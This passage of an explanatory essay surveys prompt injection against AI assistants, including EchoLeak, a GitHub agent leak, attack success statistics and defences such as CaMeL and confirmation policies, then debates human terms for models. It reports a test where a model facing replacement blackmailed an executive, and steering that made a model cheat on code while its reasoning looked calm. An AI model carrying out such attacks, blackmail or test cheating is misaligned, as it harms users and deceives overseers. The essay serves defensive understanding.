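The supplier-list email is hard for a filter to catch because it contains no obvious command. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents, succeeded partly by exploiting this weakness. Microsoft had filters meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. According to Willison, researchers at Aim Labs got past them with an email that seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI. The researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed it.

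Blocking known phrases works even less well because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. Hamiel's 2023 doubts about catching bad input have held up.

Safeguards around a model stop some attacks. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that in tests where Claude Opus 4 operated a computer, it resisted 71 per cent of injection attacks without safeguards and 89 per cent with them. Willison was unimpressed, writing that in application security "99% is a failing grade". An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose the attacks that work, so an average over a fixed set of attacks can make a system look safer than it is.

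Later figures from Anthropic, which VentureBeat reported in 2026, show the effect of repeated attempts. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and attackers had succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded within about 25 attempts. Every attempt must therefore have failed in some scenarios, while in others attackers succeeded only after many attempts.

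*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported near-zero success rates for attackers. It adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated search, training and human testers, and these attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. The defences included filters, extra training and ways of marking untrusted text, so the result is a warning about three of the four repairs. The defences may still work against a careless attacker, but the original tests had mostly used attacks designed without them in mind.

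### Training the assistant to resist

OpenAI now trains new models on adaptive attacks from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. OpenAI reports that, in scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on, it found a successful indirect injection against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. Such an attacker can be much more effective than the people the term "social engineering" brings to mind.

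An early version of GPT-Red also found an attack that uses fake reasoning, much like the forged reasoning Ye and colleagues studied. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's next model did better still. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, gives separate results for direct and indirect injection. The table below shows how often attacks succeeded. The figure for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

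| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, GPT-Red's attacks | about 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Indirect injection, GPT-Red's attacks | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Indirect injection, Gray Swan's attacks, 15 attempts | 27.0 | 8.5 |

GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded about 18 times less often on Astra than on its predecessor. In the test with Gray Swan, an outside company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, the success rate fell by a factor of about three. The two rates are measured differently, since Gray Swan's is the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. But a model trained against GPT-Red is likely to do especially well against it, so the outside test is probably a better guide to what a new attacker would achieve. Gray Swan's test used 1,810 attacks across coding, computer use and other tools, with Astra's safeguards switched on.

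A model that rarely fails one injection test can fail another often. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 96 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. But in an OpenAI browsing task with a simulated message board, it followed improper instructions posted there in 52 per cent of samples. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so 52 per cent isn't a typical rate. Astra interacted with the board in 27 per cent of samples but never followed its improper instructions.

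The test closest to the firm's email assistant involved dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra and handle email and other work. OpenAI ran 100 simulations, each sending a dot 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks from GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red revised each email after seeing how the dot had responded, and none of 2,638 attempts succeeded. Zero successes in 100 simulations is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent of simulations, but the dots did far better than the agents in He and colleagues' study.

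In the conversations that OpenAI inspected, dots often flagged suspicious requests, held back from risky actions and asked the user. Schneier and Raghavan wanted an interruption reflex to produce this behaviour, which is also how a well-trained clerk should act. Developers can therefore at least partly achieve the defence that the social engineering vocabulary suggests. However, the dots also had a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, and OpenAI did not report how they would have behaved without it.

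These figures date from September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

OpenAI also uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security engineering, to plan for attacks that training doesn't stop. OpenAI defines a source as a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page or an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so designers look for places where a source could lead to a sink and put a safeguard between them.

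One such safeguard is Safe Url. Opening a web address can reveal information, because the address may contain data that the site's owner will receive. Safe Url is designed to detect when an agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies it to browsing, searches and bookmarks in several products.

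OpenAI reports that most known attacks of this kind fail earlier because the model refuses, but gives no figure for how many of the rest Safe Url catches. Asking the user also leaves part of the decision to someone who may be busy or may not understand the request. Showing the exact information to be sent helps, because someone who sees a client's address about to go to an unknown website has a specific reason to refuse.

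Willison gives builders a simpler test, the "lethal trifecta". An agent is at risk when it has access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send information out. In May 2025, two researchers placed a request in a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a user asked their agent to look at the project's open issues, the agent published the names of the user's private projects. Each permission was reasonable by itself, and removing any one of the three would have prevented the leak. The firm could let its email assistant draft replies to strangers but require a person to send them.

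Limits written in ordinary code can also fail. In EchoLeak, Copilot was supposed to display links only to approved destinations, but Microsoft had not applied the rule to a less common way of writing links. Its list of approved sites for images was also broad enough to include one that would pass information on to an outside address. Microsoft could find and correct these software mistakes, but nobody can do the same for every email that might mislead a model. This is the strongest reason to rely on such limits, even though mistakes in the code can defeat them.

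They also protect against mistakes that happen without an attacker, which a builder who thinks only about injected text might never consider. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office work, ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions made the tasks difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 per cent of the relevant tasks, and Astra in 6.8 per cent. Adding the confirmation policy reduced these rates to 7.4 and 4.3 per cent. It did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3 per cent without the policy and 4.5 with it.

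### Tracking where text came from

If role confusion is the problem, the obvious fix is to make the model better at distinguishing its user's words from a stranger's. David C notes that marking untrusted text, as Microsoft has tried, can make injection harder. But Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh a role tag, and adaptive attacks defeated methods of marking text, among other defences.

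Ordinary software can track sources more reliably, because it can label a piece of text and keep the label whatever the text says. David C describes work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on stopping prompt injection through design. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), introduces a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks the firm's assistant to send Anna the document she requests in her latest email. CaMeL handles the request in several steps:

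1. A model that receives only the user's request writes a short program: find Anna's latest email, extract the name of the document, fetch it and send it to her.
2. A second model, which has no tools, processes the email and extracts the document's name.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records that the name came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks a rule, for example that a document may go only to people who already have access to it.

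A command hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. The attacker could still make the second model return the wrong name, such as the name of the supplier list. The software would then refuse to send the list unless Anna was allowed to see it. This is close to Hardy's remedy, since the permission is attached to the data and the program doesn't have to judge anyone's honesty.

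Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security in a standard test of agents, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The guarantee covers actions that break the rules, so its value depends on someone writing good rules. It does not ensure that a summary is true, so an email could still lead the second model to falsely report that a supplier's prices had doubled, and the user might act on that.

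*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes several related designs for different jobs. In one, the agent fixes its list of actions before it processes any outside text. This works well for an assistant that sends a daily summary, because the list is the same every day, but much less well for one that handles complaints, because the right action depends on what the customer has written.

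### Whether the choice of words matters

These differences do not always change the recommended defence. OpenAI starts from social engineering and David C from the confused deputy, yet both advise builders to limit what an agent can do. For the supplier list, either approach would lead a careful builder to restrict access to the file.

The advice differs on how to limit an agent's permissions. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls that a human would have in a similar situation. A firm usually gives a clerk permissions that go with the job, and these stay the same whoever's email the clerk is reading. Under the rule that David C recommends, the assistant's permissions would change with the text it processes. It could open the supplier list for the purchasing manager, but would lose that access when it opened a stranger's message. An assistant with the clerk's fixed permissions would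 be more useful but also more vulnerable to attack.

It also differs on what to do as models improve. An employer may give a clerk with a good record more responsibility, and OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person could. A builder who accepts the comparison might see Astra's results as a reason to relax the limits. David C advises against using a model at all where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which a lower average failure rate does not remove. Suppose a company runs 10,000 assistants and each receives one skilled attack a week. If 0.21 per cent of the attacks succeed, there will be about 21 breaches a week. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each assistant can reach, so the limits still matter even when the model is more reliable than any clerk.

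The choice of term also affects spending. A builder who thinks of injection may buy a filter, while one who thinks of a gullible employee may pay for a better-trained model. Either may help, but against a persistent attacker the evidence favours spending first on keeping private data separate from untrusted text and outgoing messages. Training then reduces how often the system has to rely on that separation.

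### Who answers for a successful attack

The attacker is to blame in all four descriptions, but firms also want to know who should have prevented the loss. Calling an attack an injection makes it sound like a product flaw that the vendor should fix. EchoLeak, for example, was listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Microsoft fixed it. The employee who had asked Copilot an innocent question did not have to do anything.

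Calling an attack social engineering suggests a different culprit, because organisations often blame the person who fell for the fraud, or whoever trained them. A model cannot answer for its mistake, so the blame passes to the company that trained it or the user who trusted it. In the GitHub case, Willison knew of no good fix and advised people experimenting with such tools to be very careful. That may have been the best advice available, but it left users to manage a risk created by how several products worked together.

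Describing injection as a confused deputy problem raises the question of who gave the program its privileges. Often it was the firm that connected the model to its files, rather than the model's developer or user, so David C addresses system designers and the people in an organisation who own the risk. Describing it as role confusion shifts attention to the developer, because only the developer can change how the model responds to tags, although a firm could add source tracking like CaMeL's. None of these terms settles legal liability, but a firm that adopts one may overlook work it should do itself.

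Responsibility can also be shared between the user and the developer. When human testers attacked dots, OpenAI found that the attacks that remained possible typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several applications. A user who tells an agent to do whatever its emails require has made an attack easier. But OpenAI also strengthened the confirmation policy and retested some scenarios in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission, so it still treated preventing these attacks as partly its own responsibility.

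## Anthropomorphism: the case against human terms, and the replies

A firm that speaks of a gullible assistant or a confused deputy is using words for people. Critics of anthropomorphism think such words do harm. Different critics make different parts of the case, which has four premises:

1. Words such as "deceive", "persuade" and "trust" imply that the target has states such as beliefs and motives.
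2. Language models lack these states, or nobody can show that they have them.
3. People who use the words therefore make false predictions about models.
4. False predictions lead to poor defences and misplaced blame.

### What the words imply

In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) distinguish psychological words by how much they imply. "Memory" has its own technical meaning in computing, so few people confuse a computer's memory with a person's. "Learning" is broad enough to cover both people and machines. They ask for more care with "rich" terms such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute mental states to others). Psychologists have argued for decades over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

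By this standard, "deceive" is a rich term because it requires a false belief. "Persuade" is rich when it means changing someone's attitude, but much less so when it means raising a compliance rate. "Priming", applied to sentence forms, implies little beyond one sentence affecting the next. So the first premise holds for some words in some uses, but not for human terms in general.

Speakers can also use a word without meaning everything it could imply. The statistics blog post *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (Jessica, 2026) gives the example of saying that a dog wants to go out. Nobody takes this to mean that the dog has reflected on its wants. The computer scientist John McCarthy defended anthropomorphism on similar grounds in 1983, arguing that mental words help people understand what a machine will do and how to design it.

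Readers may not know how much of a term's everyday meaning a writer intends. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that many AI terms have both a rich everyday meaning and a much narrower technical one. A vendor could advertise an agent that "can't be deceived" and then explain, after a fraud, that the phrase referred to the agent's score on one test.

### Whether a model has beliefs

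In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that it makes little sense to credit a chatbot with literal beliefs. They illustrate their view with a game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot agrees to think of an object and the player tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot only generates answers that fit its earlier ones. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object, because it never had a particular one in mind.

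One proposal is to describe a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, the character can have beliefs, intentions and a wish to survive, though the chatbot itself has none of these. A user who jailbreaks the chatbot would then be getting it to play a different character, not exposing its true nature.

This argument applies less fully to current models for two reasons. First, Shanahan and colleagues noted that a chatbot could keep to one object by recording it in hidden text, which current reasoning models can do. Second, they were discussing models with only basic training, and thought further training might blur the distinction between the chatbot and its character.

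The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead held that something has beliefs in the full sense if we can predict its behaviour well by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that the test is whether this works, and works more efficiently than other methods. A good chess computer, for example, passes this test.

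This test is harder to pass than it sounds. In twenty questions, the stance leads us to expect that the chatbot will name the same object each time, but it doesn't. The agent that leaked the supplier list would pass if it reliably acted as though it falsely believed it had permission, for example by stopping if the manager denied the story. Dennett would then say that the agent believed the email. A critic who disagreed would have to explain what else belief requires.

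The philosopher Keith Frankish answers, as Jessica reports, that what people say fits with much else that they do, whereas a chatbot has no other behavior to support its statements. He would credit a chatbot with only one desire, to play the game of conversation. The contrast is weaker for agents because they also act, for example by paying a fraudster after accepting a false confirmation.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, invokes an old rule from animal research that nobody should credit a complex mental process if a simpler explanation is available. It applies the rule to a study reporting that models often "know" when they are being tested. The models in that study had sorted transcripts of conversations into tests and real use. Sorting transcripts does not show that a model knows when it is being tested itself,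 just as telling indoor photographs from outdoor ones does not show that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors.

This evidence does not establish that models lack beliefs. For a particular attack, though, it is usually correct to say that nobody has shown a false belief caused it to succeed.

### Names chosen before the evidence

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised programmers who name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" after what they hope it does. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", because programmers who use them assume what they still have to prove. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends the criticism to tests that researchers name after the skill they hope to measure.

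Research on attacks has the same problem. If the Wharton study had called its "commitment" condition "earlier exchange", fewer readers would have assumed that the model had committed itself to anything.

Summerfield and colleagues describe a field that went badly wrong in this way. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers raised some of the apes almost as their own children, interpreted the signs themselves and wrote down the most impressive examples. One of them, Herb Terrace, then recorded every interaction with a chimpanzee called Nim and analysed the results statistically. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, only repeated a demand for an orange, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

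Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers do not want. They list reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did, which may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating some experiments with a harmless story. A model that wavers between an order to finish a task and an order to shut itself down may also waver between two desserts when the instructions conflict, which nobody would find frightening.

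These critics want better tests because they take the risk of scheming seriously. But the history they cite does not show that human terms cause bad science. Terrace also began by asking, in human terms, whether an ape could form sentences, and that question led to a prediction that the recordings could refute.

Human terms have a mixed record of predicting the results of attacks on models. "Persuasion" wrongly implies that forged reasoning needs a plausible argument, and "commitment" wrongly implies that a harmless first question should raise compliance. But social cues did raise compliance in the Wharton study, as human psychology would predict. Software terms such as "injection" can also mislead. False predictions from either vocabulary do the most harm when nobody tests them.

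### Poor defences and misplaced blame

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) gives "sycophantic" as an example of a word that may narrow the search for remedies. Researchers use it for a model that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. The word might lead a developer to write prompts about independence or self-assertion, as if the model lacked confidence, when changes to the training data or to how the model processes a request might work better.

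But a remedy designed for people can also work on a model. He and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 written safety rules, which worked but also made it refuse honest requests more often. Limits on access also protect a firm, whether or not people thought of them by describing attacks in human terms.

The argument about blame is harder to dismiss. Shevlin and Halina call some rich terms "thick concepts", meaning that they express a value judgement as well as a description. Calling an agent gullible blames it, although it cannot be held responsible for anything, and draws attention away from whoever gave it access to the firm's files. Ibrahim and Cheng cite a 2024 paper in which Jessica Dai argues that treating AI as capable of moral decisions makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for the harm it does.

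Avoiding human terms does not settle who is responsible either. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who has sent real money to a fraudster would find little comfort in learning that the agent was only playing a role. English fraud law avoids the problem by judging what the attacker said and intended, regardless of what happened inside the machine.

### Human terms in research papers

Ibrahim and Cheng measured how common human terms have become in research. They used AnthroScore, a method that Cheng and colleagues published in 2024. Software hides the name of the technology in a sentence and has a small language model, RoBERTa, estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score for technology x in sentence s is

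A(sₓ) = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

The score is above zero when a human pronoun fits better than "it". If RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.6 and "it" 0.2 in the sentence "The model refuses the request", the ratio is 3 and the score is positive. In "The model has eight billion parameters", "it" should fit better, so the score should be negative. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero.

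They applied this to 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mentioned a system, network or model. The anthropomorphic share rose from 34 to 40 per cent over the two years. Among abstracts on large language models, it rose from just over 40 to 48 per cent. In a separate collection of papers on language processing, it rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. The share in that collection was highest for papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems, and lowest for those on older topics such as grammar.

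The gap between 11 per cent in one collection and 34 per cent in the other, about a year apart, is too large to be a plausible trend. The change within each collection is therefore safer evidence than the level in either. The score also doesn't show whether a phrase reflects a mistaken belief or is just convenient. For example, "refuses" is the normal technical word for a model declining a request, and a writer who uses it may have no false beliefs about the model.

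Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with five assumptions that they think lie behind the words:

- **Training:** methods that suit people also suit models. They point to models that process text as raw bytes instead of pieces of words, and to others that work through a problem without putting each step into language.
- **Alignment:** a safe model must reason about human values. Developers could instead write detailed rules for each role, or borrow methods that engineers use to keep a machine within set limits.
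- **Evaluation:** tests made for people measure what models can do. Such tests can miss failures peculiar to models, such as doing worse on a task because it was rare in the training text.
- **Explaining behaviour:** human-like output deserves a human judgement or has a human intention behind it. A false statement may be a product of the context, not a sign of a deceitful character.
- **Use:** talking to a model is like talking to a person. Forms and structured prompts sometimes work better than conversation.

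The assumption about explaining behaviour is the most relevant to attacks, because "deceived" and "persuaded" describe an outcome by what supposedly happened in the target's mind. The assumption about evaluation also matters, because a researcher who tests only tactics that work on people won't discover that a meaningless string also works.

Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the field has relied too heavily on anthropomorphic thinking, but they do not want researchers to give up human terms. They recommend using both anthropomorphic and non-anthropomorphic approaches. They credit anthropomorphic thinking with advances such as prompting models to work step by step, and concede that some of it may be inevitable, and even desirable, for systems that learn from human writing.

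### What a ban on human terms would hide

A model that learns to predict human writing has to predict what frightened, flattered and angry people do next. It may therefore develop internal patterns that correspond to those states and affect its own output. A researcher who refused on principle to describe models with words like "frightened" would have little reason to look for those patterns.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. They then ran the stories through the model, averaged its internal activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave each emotion an "emotion vector",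 a direction in the model's internal activity.

One test checked whether the vectors tracked meaning and not just vocabulary, using prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user reported taking a painkiller. As the reported dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The researchers then changed the model's internal activations directly, a technique called steering. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64 and ranked the activities using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

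Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one set of tests, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. It used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate rose to 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and weakened "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite.

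Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) concludes that avoiding human terms has drawbacks. When it describes a model as acting "desperate", the word refers to "a specific, measurable pattern of neural activity". Strengthening this pattern made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it could not complete honestly. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone who judged the model only by its text would have missed the cause.

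Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, and they found clear differences from human emotion. The same vectors became active for the assistant, the user and characters in a story, and they tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words. The vectors showed no lasting mood, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

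The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even the researchers' term "functional emotions" is too strong. They argue that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how a person responds to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They accept that the model does something like interpreting but find no evidence that it reorganises its responses in this way. They also note that brain activity varies a good deal from one instance of fear to another, whereas the study found one consistent vector. That looks to them more like the concept of fear than the state.

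The point about consistency is weak, because averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much they vary. The point about reorganisation is stronger but needs an experiment. The steps of a model's computation are fixed, but the weight it gives each earlier word depends on the text. Researchers could measure whether steering the model towards fear concentrates that weight on the threatening parts of a prompt.

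*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotions at all. They might instead represent features of the situation, such as how tight the constraints are or whether anyone is watching. People describe hard situations in emotional language, so the emotions and the situations would tend to occur together, and the method can't separate them. If this is right, "desperate" is still a useful label for predicting blackmail, but "few options left" would be more accurate.

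None of these experiments tested an attack by an outsider, so they do not show that threats or flattery work through such patterns. Similar experiments could test this. If a threat made the "afraid" vector more active, and suppressing the vector removed the threat's effect on compliance, that would support saying that the attacker had frightened the model, at least in a functional sense.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), an older study, also traces human-like behaviour to human writing. It estimated which training passages had most influenced particular answers. When an early AI assistant played the part of a hostile machine, the most influential passages were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Role play was therefore a good description of that behaviour, and it suggested that changing the training text could change the behaviour.

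### Other ways to write the sentence

Writers who want to keep a human term without its implications have several options. Suppose the travel company's assistant has instructions to discuss only travel, but answers a question about football after a customer compliments it. The table gives one description of this and five alternatives. The figures in the last row are invented.

| Wording | Sentence | Gained | Lost |
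|---|---|---|---|
| Plain human term | The customer persuaded the assistant to discuss football. | Short and clear | Suggests that the assistant changed its mind |
| "As if" | The assistant answered as if the customer had persuaded it. | Makes no claim about the cause | Clumsy when repeated |
| Role play | The assistant played a clerk whom the customer had persuaded. | Allows for a change of character | Claims a cause that may be wrong |
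| New word | The assistant showed a parahuman response to the compliment. | Marks a likeness without claiming experience | Needs explaining, and leaves the likeness vague |
| Scare quotes | The customer "persuaded" the assistant to discuss football. | Warns the reader | Does not say what to doubt |
| Measurement | Adding a compliment raised the share of answers about football from 10 to 40 per cent. | States what happened, so others can check it | Longer, and covers only this compliment and this assistant |

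The phrase "as if" is accurate, but people tend to forget the caution it expresses. Jessica observes that people are bad at noticing when they have slipped from reasoning "as if" to projecting human qualities onto a machine. A writer may use the phrase in an introduction and drop it by the conclusion, and newspapers will probably drop it sooner.

Describing a model's behavior as role play lets a writer keep all the everyday words for beliefs and wishes. A footnote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) suggests that this framing allows anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity". It fits the sister example in the Wharton study, where the prompt set a scene, better than it fits a command hidden in a web page, where nobody has given the agent a character to play.

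Shevlin and Halina favour new words where a machine works differently from a person. They point out that psychologists coined "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning", which later entered everyday speech. A new word is most useful when there is a way to tell whether it applies. The role probes produce a score for "role confusion", but researchers who disagree about whether a response is "parahuman" have no agreed way to settle it.

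Jessica prefers "so-called reasoning" or "fake thinking trace" for the intermediate steps a model writes. "So-called", like scare quotes, expresses doubt without giving a reason. Calling the trace "fake" amounts to claiming that no thinking took place, which needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does.

Defining a term by what an experiment measured is the most informative option, though readers can still misunderstand a defined term. "Functional emotions" is carefully defined, but many readers will remember only "emotions". Similarly, Meincke and colleagues define persuasion broadly, and someone who reads only their paper's title will assume the everyday meaning. Such misunderstandings are less likely when the measurement appears in the same sentence as the human word, as in "The compliment persuaded the assistant, in the sense that it discussed football in 40 per cent of conversations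 instead of 10."
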